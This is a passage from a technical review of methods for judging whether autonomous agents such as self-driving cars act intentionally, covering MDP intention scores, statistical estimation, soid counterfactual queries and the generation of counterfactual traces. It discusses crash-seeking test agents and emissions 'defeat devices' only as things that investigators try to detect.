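The proof starts from the fact that every run either reaches the event set or never does. A policy that reaches it with probability $P_\pi(s)$ therefore avoids it with probability $1 - P_\pi(s)$. The policy that is best at avoiding the event is the one least likely to reach it, so the highest probability of avoidance is $1 - P_{\min}(s)$ and the lowest is $1 - P_{\max}(s)$. Agency for avoidance is the difference:

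$$\sigma'(s) = \big(1 - P_{\min}(s)\big) - \big(1 - P_{\max}(s)\big) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s) = \sigma(s).$$

The quotient for avoidance is

$$\rho'(s) = \frac{\big(1 - P_\pi(s)\big) - \big(1 - P_{\max}(s)\big)}{\sigma(s)} = \frac{P_{\max}(s) - P_\pi(s)}{\sigma(s)} = 1 - \rho(s).$$

Because the weights are also the same, the result holds for traces too. In the four-state example, the agent's shortfalls from the maximum are 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. They sum to 0.25, and $0.25/1.3 \approx 0.19$, which is one minus 0.81.

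So neither side can gain anything by rephrasing the question. The result also means that a car's behaviour is found "non-intentional" only if it acts like a car that is trying to avoid a collision. With limits of 0.25 and 0.75, its quotient for hitting the pedestrian is at most 0.25 exactly when its quotient for avoiding them is at least 0.75. A car that is indifferent to pedestrians will usually score between the limits and get no finding, although in ordinary language its collisions are not intentional either.

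The equivalence holds only if avoiding an event means that it never happens. "No collision until the car reaches its destination" is a different property. A car that parks halfway and stays there never collides, but it fails this property because it never arrives.

### Commitment along a trace

The trace quotient ignores the order of the states. Suppose two cars each pass through four states with agency 0.5 before a collision. The first has quotients of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the second has the same values in reverse. Both traces have a quotient of 0.55, even though the first car began to act towards a collision and kept doing so, while the second stopped doing so after two states.

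Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the quotient could measure the agent's commitment. The thesis defines commitment separately, in a way that depends on order. The idea comes from Cohen and Levesque, who in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) built a logic of intention on persistent goals. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger explain in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that an agent has a persistent goal if it has chosen that something will be true later, believes that it is not true yet, and will not give up the choice until it believes the goal has been achieved or is impossible. In this logic, intending an action means having a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it.

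A policy does not reveal what the agent believes, so Cano Córdoba substitutes the computed probabilities. With a small tolerance $\delta_B$ and a high threshold $\delta_I$, the agent is committed to the event along a trace $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ if there is some position $k$ such that, for every $i \ge k$,

$$\big(P_{\max}(s_i) > \delta_B \ \text{ and } \ P_{\min}(s_i) < 1 - \delta_B\big) \ \Rightarrow\ \rho(s_i) \ge \delta_I.$$

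From $k$ onwards, the agent must keep its intention quotient high in every state except those where even the best policy has almost no chance of reaching the event, or where the event is almost certain anyway.

In the four-state trace, with $\delta_B = 0.05$ and $\delta_I = 0.75$, the event is still undecided in the first three states. Their quotients are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.75, which all meet the threshold $\delta_I$. The fourth state is exempt because the collision has happened. The agent is therefore committed from the start. If $\delta_I$ were 0.8, the third state would fail, and the only possible $k$ would be that of the collision state.

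That last case shows a flaw in the definition. Every reference trace ends in the event, where $P_{\min}$ is 1 and the state is exempt. Setting $k = n$ therefore satisfies the condition for any agent, even a car that did everything it could to stop. The obvious fix is to require several states from $k$ onwards in which the event was still open. One such state would not be enough, because the toy car that brakes in *far* and drives on in *near* would count as committed based on a single decision.

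Commitment can also conflict with the trace quotient. One of the thesis's illustrations shows an agent that keeps the probability of the event close to the maximum until the last state, where it drops towards the minimum. Cano Córdoba considers this too late to exonerate the agent, and the weighted quotient supports that judgement. But the agent does not meet the definition of commitment, because its quotient is low in a state where the event could still either happen or be avoided. This does not affect the finding, because the decision rule uses only agency and the quotient. Commitment is more useful for describing when the agent began to act towards the event and whether it stopped.

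Replacing beliefs with probabilities also has a drawback. If a car's sensors lose the pedestrian, the car may abandon the pursuit because its software registers the pedestrian as gone. A persistent goal permits this, but the thesis's definition does not as long as the model still gives the best policy a fair chance of a hit. Agents also drop goals for reasons unrelated to success or failure, as when a car breaks off the pursuit to protect its bodywork. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises Cohen and Levesque for leaving such reasons unanalysed, and the thesis's definition does not cover them either.

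Creel and colleagues discuss two objections by Munindar Singh to Cohen and Levesque's original logic. The first is that an agent can have a persistent goal that is bound to come true even if the agent does nothing about it. The quotient avoids this objection because it compares the agent with other policies and gives no credit for luck. The second objection is that an agent in this logic cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it cannot have the goal of having done what it has just done. The quotient has a similar problem if the model ends at the first collision, since a car that then reverses over the pedestrian gets no score for the second collision. Creel and colleagues solve the problem in the logic by tying each repetition to a different outcome. In an MDP, the investigator can record the number of collisions in the state and treat the second as a separate event.

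### Estimating the score by simulation

When an investigator estimates $P_\pi(s)$ by statistical model checking, each simulated run must continue until the event has happened or become impossible, for example because the car has left the street. Stopping earlier would make the estimate too low.

Hoeffding's bound gives the number of runs needed. To bring the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1 - \alpha$, it is enough to make

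$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this comes to $\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 runs.

Even if the highest and lowest probabilities are exact, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the agent's probability becomes an error of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the quotient, where $\sigma$ is the agency. At agency 0.18, an error of 0.05 becomes 0.28. If the case study had used 738 simulated runs instead of exact computation, its quotient of 0.73 would have been consistent with any true value from 0.45 to 1. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of agency, so reducing the quotient's error to 0.05 would take 2,050 runs at agency 0.6 and 22,771 at agency 0.18.

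The investigator does not need that many runs for every state in the trace, because the trace quotient depends only on the average of the agent's probabilities. Hoeffding's bound also holds for independent runs with different chances of success, so for a trace of six states, 123 runs from each state (738 in total) are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05.

For a single state, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. At an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's bound. They warn against the textbook interval based on the normal approximation, which contains the true value less often than it should. If a careful car hits nobody in 738 runs, the textbook interval has zero width, which implies that a collision is impossible, whereas the Clopper–Pearson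 interval extends to 0.5%. Of the ten tools in their survey that could run until they reached a requested precision, only two used a provably sound method by default.

Running simulations until the interval looks narrow enough is also unsafe, though tempting when the quotient is close to a threshold. The interval's guarantee applies to a number of runs fixed in advance, and an investigator who checks after every run has many chances to stop when the interval is misleading. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the investigator checks them. With either kind of interval, a finding should require the whole interval to lie beyond the threshold.

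The highest and lowest probabilities are harder to estimate than the agent's own, because simulating the agent shows only what its own policy does, and the investigator has yet to find the policies that produce the other two. The usual approach is to sample every action, put an interval around each transition probability, and use those intervals to compute bounds on the best policy. Kueffner and colleagues found that most existing versions of this procedure reuse the same confidence level each time they repeat it, which invalidates the guarantee. Their method corrects this and needs about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. The remaining errors still combine in the quotient. In the first state of the four-state trace, if all three probabilities can be off by up to 0.05, the quotient could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

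## Putting counterfactual questions in a form a machine can answer

The recorded collision in the case study had agency of only 0.18, which was too low to support a finding for or against intent. To learn more, the investigator has to ask what the same car would have done in different circumstances. Such questions are vague in ordinary speech. For example, "Would the car have braked on a dry road?" does not specify how fast the car was going, where the pedestrian was or how long the car had to react.

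### The parts of a counterfactual question

A complete counterfactual question specifies what changes, when it changes, what stays the same, and what the investigator wants to know about the agent. In the toy model of the crossing, an investigator could change the road from wet to dry when the car reaches *near*, keep the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and ask whether the car brakes. Whether the car would still have hit the pedestrian is a different question, because the answer depends on the tyres and the pedestrian's next step as well as the car's software.

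The hardest part is deciding which facts to hold fixed. Someone who says that an unused match would have lit if struck is assuming that the match is dry and the room contains oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a puzzle that Nelson Goodman found in such assumptions in 1947. The speaker can't hold every other fact fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Nor does it help to keep only the facts that would still have held if the match had been struck, because identifying them requires another counterfactual. Likewise, the investigator of the collision has to leave open whether the car would still have decided to drive on.

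A counterfactual question can also imply changes to the past. If the road had been dry, it probably had not rained that afternoon, so the car might have arrived faster and the pedestrian might have set out earlier. An investigator who included these changes would be studying different events from the ones that happened. The simplest remedy is to keep the past fixed and change only the road's condition, even though a real road could not dry instantly.

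### "Would" and "might"

The philosopher David Lewis opened his 1973 book on counterfactuals with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) recounts that Lewis took this to mean that kangaroos topple over in every possible state of affairs that is as similar to ours as their having no tails permits, so "would" covers all the closest cases.

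"Might" is weaker than "would". DeRose (1994) contrasts saying that a person *would* have found a penny by looking in their pocket with saying that they *might* have. On Lewis's view, the second statement only denies that they would *not* have found one. Philosophers dispute this equivalence, but it lets a computer treat "would" as "in all cases" and "might" as "in some case".

It is still difficult to say which cases are the closest. An investigator can avoid this problem by naming a family of altered situations and taking "all" to mean every member. This is nearer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the strict analysis than to Lewis's. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a speaker says that they would have won a race if they had been an Olympic athlete, but not if they had been an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. Lewis can accept both statements, because the speaker's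 legs are sound in the closest cases where they are an Olympic athlete. If the family contains every case where the speaker is an Olympic athlete, the first statement is false, and the investigator has to exclude the broken legs explicitly.

Under the strict reading, a behaviour that occurs in every member of a family still occurs in every member when the family is narrowed, and a behaviour that occurs in some member still occurs in some member when the family is widened. A manufacturer who wants to show that its car might have stopped can therefore keep widening the family until it includes a case in which the car stops. The parties should agree on the family beforehand for the same reason that they should agree on the comparison policies.

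### Questioning the program

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that answers counterfactual questions about the program controlling an agent. The investigator needs the agent's code and logs, but no model of the environment. Several of the researchers had also worked on the MDP test, and the team published a shorter version of the paper under the same title in 2024.

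The tool divides the program's variables into inputs from the environment, such as another car's position and turn signal, internal state, such as stored sensor readings, and decisions, such as whether to move. It then turns the code into logic by symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs. At each branch, the method checks which ways the program could go and records the condition for each. For example, a program that moves if the other car is signalling right and otherwise stays put has two paths, which together give the formula

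$$(\text{signal} = \text{right} \land \text{move}) \ \lor\ (\text{signal} \ne \text{right} \land \text{stay}).$$

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values of the variables make such a formula true and, if so, returns such values as a concrete case. In soid, KLEE-Float carries out the symbolic execution and the solver Z3 handles the formulas.

A counterfactual in this framework has three components: the recorded history of the program's states, an altered history, and the moment they diverge, which Judson and colleagues call the keyframe. The two histories must be identical before the keyframe. The step into the altered situation need not be possible, since the investigator may "wave a magic wand" to bring it about.

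After the keyframe, the inputs from the environment stay frozen while the program finishes its reasoning. This limits the question to what the agent would have decided to do, because what happens afterwards also depends on other agents and chance. The investigator sets a time limit for the decision, since a program might run forever on inputs it has never received. If the program has not decided by then, Judson and colleagues hold the agent responsible for the delay.

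Changing inputs arbitrarily can make the results of a counterfactual test misleading. For example, a car's program may store another car's earlier positions. If an investigator moves the other car at the keyframe but leaves those stored positions unchanged, the data will show that car jumping several metres. The program's reaction may then reveal more about how it handles faulty sensor data than about what it was trying to do.

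The last ingredient is the family of altered situations. If the log places the other car at position 1.376, the investigator can replace that number with the range from 1.0 to 1.5. The family leaves out the recorded situation itself. Otherwise, the question "Might the car have moved?" would always get the answer yes for a car that did move. Let $\varphi$ describe the family, $F$ the recorded situation, $\Pi$ the program's logic and $\beta$ the behaviour in question. The agent *would* have done $\beta$ if

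$$(\varphi \land \lnot F \land \Pi) \Rightarrow \beta$$

is true for all values of the variables. It *might* have done $\beta$ if

$$\varphi \land \lnot F \land \Pi \land \beta$$

is true for at least one set of values.

The solver proves that the agent would have done $\beta$ by searching for a situation that meets the conditions but in which the agent does something else, and establishing that none exists. If the conditions contradict each other, no situation meets them, so the solver finds no exception and reports that the agent would have done $\beta$, whatever $\beta$ is. An investigator can guard against this by also checking whether the agent *might* have done $\beta$, because the answer is no when no situation meets the conditions.

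### The loop of questions

An investigation with soid starts with an empty list of facts. The investigator picks a moment from the logs, describes a situation and a behaviour, and asks whether the agent did, would or might behave that way. The answer goes on the list as a proved fact, and the investigator uses it to choose the next question. If the answer to a "would" question is no, soid also gives a counterexample, and if the answer to a "might" question is yes, it gives an example. The investigator decides when to stop and what the facts imply about blame.

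Suppose a car has entered an intersection and caused a crash. The investigator might first ask whether the program decided to move. If it did, brake failure is ruled out. The investigator could then ask whether the car might have stayed put if the other car had been at a position between 1.0 and 1.5. If so, the solver also supplies one such position, and the investigator can examine what is special about it.

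*soid*, a 2024 tool paper by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, describes the software in more detail. An investigator writes each query as a few short Python functions, which list the variables, constrain the inputs and the internal state, and define the behaviour. The function that excludes the recorded situation is optional, so an investigator who forgets it may get a "might" answer that just repeats what happened. For driving cases, the software also has a graphical interface with a slider for choosing the moment and menus for changing the other cars.

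### Three cars at an intersection

The main example is a crash between a red car and the blue car under investigation. The red car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The blue car enters the intersection, the red car goes straight instead of turning, and the blue car hits its side. The blue car is at fault, but how seriously depends on why it entered. It may have reasonably relied on the signal, been impatient and indifferent to the risk, or been looking for an opportunity to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud.

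Both the reasonable car and the crash-seeking one could truthfully explain that driving straight on was unlikely to cause a crash and brought them closer to their destination. Asking for their reasons would therefore not distinguish them, so Judson and colleagues propose two counterfactual questions instead. The first is whether a different turn signal could have led the blue car to stay where it was. The second is whether the blue car would have waited, as if to bait the red car into crossing its path, if it had arrived first and the red car had not been signalling.

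| Car | Could another signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
|---|---|---|
| reasonable | yes | no |
| impatient | no | no |
| crash-seeking | no | yes |

If the answer to the first question is yes, the car is the reasonable one. The second question is needed only if the answer is no, to distinguish a car that always goes from one that goes or waits, whichever makes a crash more likely.

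To test this, the researchers trained three cars by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator called Gym-Duckietown. All three ran the same C program with different learned decision models. The researchers rewarded the "standard" car for speed but penalised it heavily for crashes, rewarded the "impatient" car only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" car mainly for crashes. The simulator produced the crash and the logs, but soid analysed only the program. The times in the table are averages over ten runs on a workstation. A path is one route through the program's branches.

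| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Seconds | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | yes | yes | yes | 4.2 | 1 |
| Might it have stayed put with another signal? | yes | no | no | 7.7–7.8 | 3 |
| Might it have stayed put with any signal and the other car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5? | yes | no | yes | 139–280 | 19 |
| Might it have stayed put with another signal and a third car outside the intersection? | yes | no | no | 16.3–16.7 | 3 |

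The answers distinguish the three cars, but not quite as the example predicts. For the question about arriving first, the standard car's answer should be no, but it is yes because the benchmark varied the signal and the position together. The resulting set of cases contains every case from the signal question, including one in which the standard car stays put, so the answer had to be yes and adds no information about that car. Fixing the signal at "none" and varying only the position would have been a cleaner test.

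The benchmark also asks whether the car "might" have waited, as the tool paper by Judson and colleagues words it, instead of whether it "would" have. On the strict reading, "would" means that the car waits in every case, but a yes for the pathological car shows only that it waits in at least one. One such case is modest evidence of baiting, because a learned model can also behave oddly in situations that were rare in its training. The investigator would want to examine the case the solver returned, then ask whether the car waits in every case within a narrower range around it.

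The answer "no" for the impatient car is a much stronger claim, because it means that the car moves for every signal and every position in the range. Even in single precision, a computer can represent more than four million numbers between 1.0 and 1.5, so testing a few hundred of them could easily miss an exception.

Allowing a range of positions multiplied the number of paths by about six and the total computing time by roughly 20 to 30, with the extra time mostly due to symbolic execution. Adding the irrelevant third car doubled the time but created no new paths.

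Judson and colleagues also compared "Would it always move?" with "Might it ever stay put?", which are the same question with the answers reversed, and report nearly identical times. That is true for the small families, but for the range of positions, the pathological car took 166 seconds with the first wording and 280 with the second. Most of the gap comes from symbolic execution, which should do the same work either way, so the wording is probably not the cause.

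The experiment shows that the questions can distinguish three cars whose training the researchers already knew, but not how often an investigator would misjudge a car whose training was unknown.

Some crashes call for questions about more than one moment. In another example, which Judson and colleagues describe but did not run, a truck hides a pedestrian from the car. A roadside computer mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision. If the warning led the car to brake, and a correct warning would have led it to brake harder, much of the blame belongs to the roadside computer. If neither is true, the mistaken warning made little difference and the blame falls on the car. The researchers treat whether the warning led the car to brake as a factual question, but the log records only that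 the car braked after the warning. To establish that the warning caused the braking, the investigator must also ask whether the car would have braked without it.

### An error outside the decision model

A second case study concerns a program that classifies people's risk of diabetes with a decision tree. The program calculates each person's body-mass index from height and weight and passes it to the tree. The program expects metres and kilograms but receives inches and pounds. The person in the recorded case weighed about 250 pounds. If they were 70 inches tall, their correct index would be about 36, but the program would calculate 0.05. It classified them as low risk when the correct answer was high risk.

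The tool confirmed the recorded classification in 0.8 seconds. It took 4.0 seconds to establish that some other weight would have produced a high-risk result with everything else unchanged. An analysis of the decision tree alone would have missed the problem, because the tree is correct for the numbers it receives. The error is a mismatch between the program and its inputs, which soid can detect because it examines the whole program.

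Judson and colleagues conclude from the two answers that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The answers alone do not establish this, because a correct program would also classify people as high risk at some weights. The weight the solver returns is better evidence. Without the conversion, a person 70 inches tall would need to weigh 147,000 pounds to reach an index of 30, and an investigator who saw that number would immediately suspect the units.

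### Comparison with scoring in an MDP

Soid gives the investigator a proved yes or no, while an MDP gives a number between 0 and 1. A car that brakes in one altered situation out of a thousand and a car that brakes in 999 of them get the same answers from soid, because each might have braked and neither always would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for the strict analysis. Most people would say that an unflipped fair coin would have had a 50% chance of landing heads, but the strict analysis puts the chance at zero because a flip does not guarantee heads. An MDP naturally produces probabilities, but its averages can hide the single exception that a proof would reveal.

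The frozen environment is a more serious limitation. If *near* were sheer ice, the tool could prove that the car drives on there, but not that driving on made no difference. That is a question of agency, and it depends on what follows each action. A single keyframe can also miss the relevant decision. The toy car brakes in *far* and drives on in *near*, so an investigator who asks only about *far* would think it careful. Scoring in an MDP, by contrast, covers every state in the trace.

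The soid tool avoids most of the work of building a model, and Judson and colleagues describe the MDP test as needing stronger modelling assumptions. But soid requires the program's code, which must be deterministic and written in a language that a symbolic execution engine supports. In 2024 the researchers still listed support for deep neural networks as future work, so soid could not yet analyse the decision models of many modern agents. With an MDP, an investigator can obtain such an agent's policy by running the agent and observing its choices.

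Both methods assume that the software being examined is the software that caused the harm. Judson and colleagues mention the "defeat devices" that cheated emissions tests by making cars behave differently under test than on the road. They suggest tamper-resistant logging and cryptographic checks on which program ran. Without such safeguards, soid could correctly prove how one program behaves even though a different program was driving the car.

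The methods can also work together. If the program is deterministic and its code is accessible, an investigator could use soid to establish that the car never brakes for a pedestrian in some region of the crossing. The investigator could then enter that result into the MDP as part of the policy and compute how much the failure to brake raised the probability of a collision.

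## Generating counterfactual traces

If the recorded trace has too little agency, the investigator needs to examine situations where the agent would have had more influence on the event. If the trace's intention quotient falls between the thresholds, the investigator needs to know whether the agent's behaviour is similarly mixed in all circumstances or varies between them. For example, a car with a quotient of 0.5 might be mildly careless on every road, or it might brake only where braking works.

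### The loop

When the score of the reference trace supports no finding, Cano Córdoba and colleagues gather extra evidence in batches of $N$ traces:

1. Generate $N$ counterfactual traces and put them in a set $T$ with the reference trace.
2. Score each trace in $T$, and average the agencies and the quotients over the set.
3. Stop if the averages support a finding or $T$ has reached its size limit. Otherwise, add $N$ more traces and return to step 2.

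The researchers call the pooled quotient an average without specifying whether traces with more agency count for more, and the choice can change the finding. Suppose one trace has agency 0.2 and quotient 0.2, and another has agency 0.9 and quotient 0.9. Their average agency is 0.55, which is enough under the case study's thresholds. The plain average of the quotients is also 0.55, which supports no finding, but the average weighted by agency is 0.77, which counts as evidence of intentional behaviour. Weighting is the more natural reading, because the quotient of a single trace already weights its states by agency.

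Adding traces does not guarantee a finding. The recorded collision had agency of 0.18, and a finding requires an average of at least 0.5. Four new traces are enough if each has agency 0.6, but it takes sixteen if each has 0.52. If none has more than 0.5, the average stays below 0.5 however many are added. As the loop continues, the averages approach those of the whole family of traces that the investigator allows, so the choice of family matters more than the number of traces.

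Random selection also makes the result depend partly on chance. If the whole family has an average agency of 0.48, scoring all of it would not support any finding, but the average for an early batch might happen to exceed 0.5 and end the loop. An investigator can avoid this by scoring the whole family when it is small enough.

Throughout the loop, the agent's policy stays fixed and its situation changes. Much other research on counterfactuals in MDPs does the reverse. For example, *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work in which Kobialka and colleagues look for the smallest change to a policy that would make a desirable outcome very likely. This could help an engineer repair the car, but an investigator needs to know what the car was doing under its original policy.

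### Questions from an expert

The most direct source of traces is a person who knows the subject. For the crossing, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had driven slower, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road conditions had been different.

The expert has to turn each question into a complete sequence of states. This is easy if the question is about a drier road, because the positions and speeds can stay the same. It is harder if the question is about a slower car, because the car's positions have to change too. If each step lasts one second, a car travelling at 4 m/s instead of 5 m/s is 5 m further back after five steps, so it may reach the crossing after the pedestrian has left. The expert must decide whether to start the car closer so that the two still meet, and whether the pedestrian would have walked differently in front of a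 slower car.

An expert can ask about anything the model represents, but has to repeat this work for every trace. The expert's choice of questions also strongly influences the result.

### Changing the surroundings

A computer can generate counterfactual traces automatically if someone first divides the model's state variables into two groups. In Cano Córdoba's thesis, integral variables, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, describe the sequence of events. Peripheral variables, such as the amount of water on the road, describe surroundings that stay constant throughout. The method keeps the integral variables as recorded and changes the peripheral ones.

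The 2023 paper reverses the labels, so the integral variables are the ones to change. It includes the car's position and speed among them, but its formula gives each changed variable a single value for the whole trace, which, taken literally, means the car could not move. The thesis avoids this by changing only variables that were constant in the recording, so the method cannot be used to consider a slower car.

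Formally, write each state as $s = (s^{\text{int}}, s^{\text{per}})$, and let $x$ be the recorded values of the peripheral variables. The investigator chooses how far each peripheral variable may move, $\varepsilon_i$, which gives the permitted values

$$C_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, y : |x_i - y_i| \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for every peripheral variable } i \,\}.$$

If the reference trace is $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ and the event set is $E$, a sequence $(s'_1, \dots, s'_n)$ is a counterfactual trace when

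- there is one $y$ in $C_\varepsilon(x)$ such that $s'_i = (s_i^{\text{int}}, y)$ for every $i$,
- every step from $s'_i$ to $s'_{i+1}$ has a non-zero probability under at least one action, and
- $s'_n \in E$.

Both publications print "<" where the formula above has "≤". Cano Córdoba and colleagues intend a variable to keep its recorded value when $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, but with "<" no value would satisfy the formula.

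Each choice of $y$ produces at most one trace. If the road can be icy, wet or dry and the truck can be present or absent, there are six combinations, including the recorded one. Some combinations may be impossible. In the case study's model, for example, a completely cautious pedestrian never steps within reach of the car, so if the recorded pedestrian did, any trace that makes them completely cautious has probability zero and is discarded.

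Once the ranges are set, generating new traces takes little human effort. The remaining risk is that the way the variables are divided produces incoherent scenes. In the thesis, the pedestrian's visibility is integral and the truck's position is peripheral. If an investigator moved the truck out of the way but kept the pedestrian hidden, the car would be unable to see a pedestrian even though nothing blocked its view. The case study avoids this by using a single peripheral variable for whether the truck blocks the view.

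### Traces within a set distance

The most automatic method needs only a distance $d$ between states and a limit $\eta$. It accepts any possible sequence in which each state is close to the corresponding recorded state:

$$d(s_i, s'_i) < \eta \quad \text{for every } i.$$

This also allows changes to speeds and positions, but only small ones. Suppose $d$ is the number of metres between the two cars' positions and $\eta$ is 3. A car that starts level with the recorded one and drives 1 m/s slower is too far away after three steps. If the distance also covers the condition of the road, somebody has to decide how many metres a given amount of water should count as.

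Where no suitable distance exists, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest a bisimulation distance, which a computer can derive from the MDP itself. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This is a fragile condition, because the slightest change to an estimated probability can break it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore measure how far two states are from being bisimilar:

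$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big[ (1-\gamma)\,|r_s^a - r_{s'}^a| + \gamma\, K_d(P_s^a, P_{s'}^a) \Big].$$

Here $r_s^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P_s^a$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later differences. One set of probabilities can be turned into another by moving probability between states. Each move counts as the amount moved times the distance between the two states, and the Kantorovich distance $K_d$ is the smallest total that completes the change. Because $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the computer starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

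For example, suppose we compare the toy state *near* on a wet road with *near* on a dry road. If the reward is 1 in *hit* and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the distance between *hit* and *clear* is 1. Braking leads to a hit with probability 0.5 on the wet road and 0.1 on the dry road. Matching the two distributions means moving 0.4 of the probability from *hit* to *clear*, so the distance between them is 0.4. Driving on leads to a hit with probability 0.9 on both roads, so the distance for that action is 0. The distance between the two states uses the action with the larger difference, which is braking, and multiplies it by $\gamma$ to give $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$.

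The MDP in the intention test has no rewards, so the investigator has to add them. Ferns and colleagues give a small example in which all the states become bisimilar when the only reward is zero. Without added rewards, every state of the crossing would likewise be at distance zero from every other, and any possible sequence of the right length would count as close. *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016), which Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite for the distance, also includes a reward term, so it does not avoid this problem.

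The obvious reward, one for the event itself, makes the distance poorly suited to finding traces with more agency. Ferns and colleagues proved that states a small distance apart have similar optimal values, a bound that *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates. With this reward, the optimal value reflects the highest probability of the event, with later events counting for less. Rewarding avoidance instead would leave every distance unchanged, so close states must also have similar lowest probabilities, and therefore similar agency. In the example, drying the road makes the brakes more effective, which raises agency from 0.4 to 0.8 but also puts the two states 0.36 apart. An investigator who starts from a trace with too little agency would have to set $\eta$ so high that even very different states would count as close.

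The computation also takes a lot of time and memory. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, computed the distance between two neighbouring squares of a simple grid game. With 100 states, the standard method took 88 minutes and a faster one about 5 minutes. With 400 states, the standard method had not finished after two hours, and the faster one ran out of memory. The crossing model has about 120,000 states, or more than seven billion pairs. Ferns and colleagues also tested a distance that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But when later differences had a high weight, raising the limit caused an abrupt change from separating all the states to grouping them all together. An investigator who raised the limit would then go from having no counterfactual traces to having every possible one.

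### How the choice of traces affects the result

A counterfactual trace must be possible, but not necessarily for the agent under investigation. Suppose the recorded car braked on the wet road, slid, and kept its speed of 3 m/s. In the case study's model, braking on a dry road always reduces the speed by at least 1 m/s, while coasting may leave it unchanged. The dry version of the trace is therefore possible for a car that coasts, but not for the recorded car, which would have braked and slowed down.

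Using states that the agent would not normally reach does not by itself bias the score, because a state's score depends only on what the agent would do from there. Testing a policy in such states can even be useful, and *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining learned policies by changing a state's variables in small steps, does so deliberately. However, a learned policy may act arbitrarily in states that it never met in training.

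Suppose that on a dry road braking in *far* always stops the toy car, so a car that brakes there never reaches *near* and never hits anyone. If its untrained choice in *near* happens to be driving on, the dry trace *far*, *near*, *hit* still has a quotient of $(0 + 0.8)/(0.81 + 0.8) = 0.50$, which is too high to clear the car. If the untrained choice is braking, the quotient is 0. Such errors are likely to harm careful agents more, because an agent trained to cause collisions will have practised a lot near pedestrians. The investigator can compute how likely the agent is to follow each trace, and separately report the scores from states it would never reach.

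The state-variable method also requires every trace to end in the event. For a collision, this requirement is redundant, because a collision depends only on positions and the method keeps those as recorded. In both publications, the distance version's condition is printed as $s_n \in E$ rather than $s'_n \in E$. Since $s_n$ is the final state of the *reference* trace, the condition is always true, and the method would accept near misses. The prime was most likely left out by mistake, but this can't be checked against the case study, which did not use the distance version.

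A state's score ignores what happened next, so requiring traces to include the event does not presume guilt. The requirement does affect which states count. On the wet road, the toy car that brakes in *far* and drives on in *near* has a quotient of 0.43 along *far*, *near*, *hit*. But from *far* it usually goes straight to *clear*, and adding the trace *far*, *clear*, *clear* lowers its pooled quotient to 0.31. For the car that drives on in *far* and brakes in *near*, the same addition raises the quotient from 0.32 to 0.38. Leaving out harmless endings thus gives more weight to what an agent does just before the event, which counts against a car that brakes only in *far* and in favour of one that brakes only in *near*.

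Cano Córdoba and colleagues also allow the investigator to favour traces with high agency. In the state *near*, agency is 0 on sheer ice, 0.4 on the wet road and 0.8 on the dry road. The average over all three roads is 0.4, which is too low for a finding about any car. Leaving out the ice raises the average to 0.6, which is enough to find intentional behaviour in a car that always drives on and non-intentional behaviour in a car that always brakes. For these two cars, the preference makes a verdict easier to reach without favouring either verdict.

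Selecting for high-agency states can bias the result when the agent behaves differently depending on how much influence it has. Suppose a car drives on in *near* when the road is wet and brakes there when it is dry. With one wet and one dry version of the state, its quotient is $0.4/1.2 = 0.33$, which supports no finding. Adding a second dry version, in which the truck is absent, lowers the quotient to $0.4/2.0 = 0.20$, and the car is cleared. The weighted average already gives high-agency states more weight, so selecting for them counts agency twice.

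Preferring high-agency traces also weakens the agency threshold as a safeguard. The pooled average can be high even when the car had little control in the recorded collision, so the investigator should report the recorded trace's own agency beside it. A high-agency situation also may not distinguish between rival aims, such as hitting the pedestrian and merely arriving quickly. But agency depends only on the model and the comparison policies, so an investigator can select traces for it without seeing how the agent behaves. An investigator who selected traces after seeing the quotients could pick the ones that supported a preferred verdict.

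## A worked case: three cars and one collision

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the whole procedure on one collision. They scored the recorded trace, found it insufficient for a verdict, generated altered versions of it, and then repeated the analysis for three cars they had built to behave differently.

### The street

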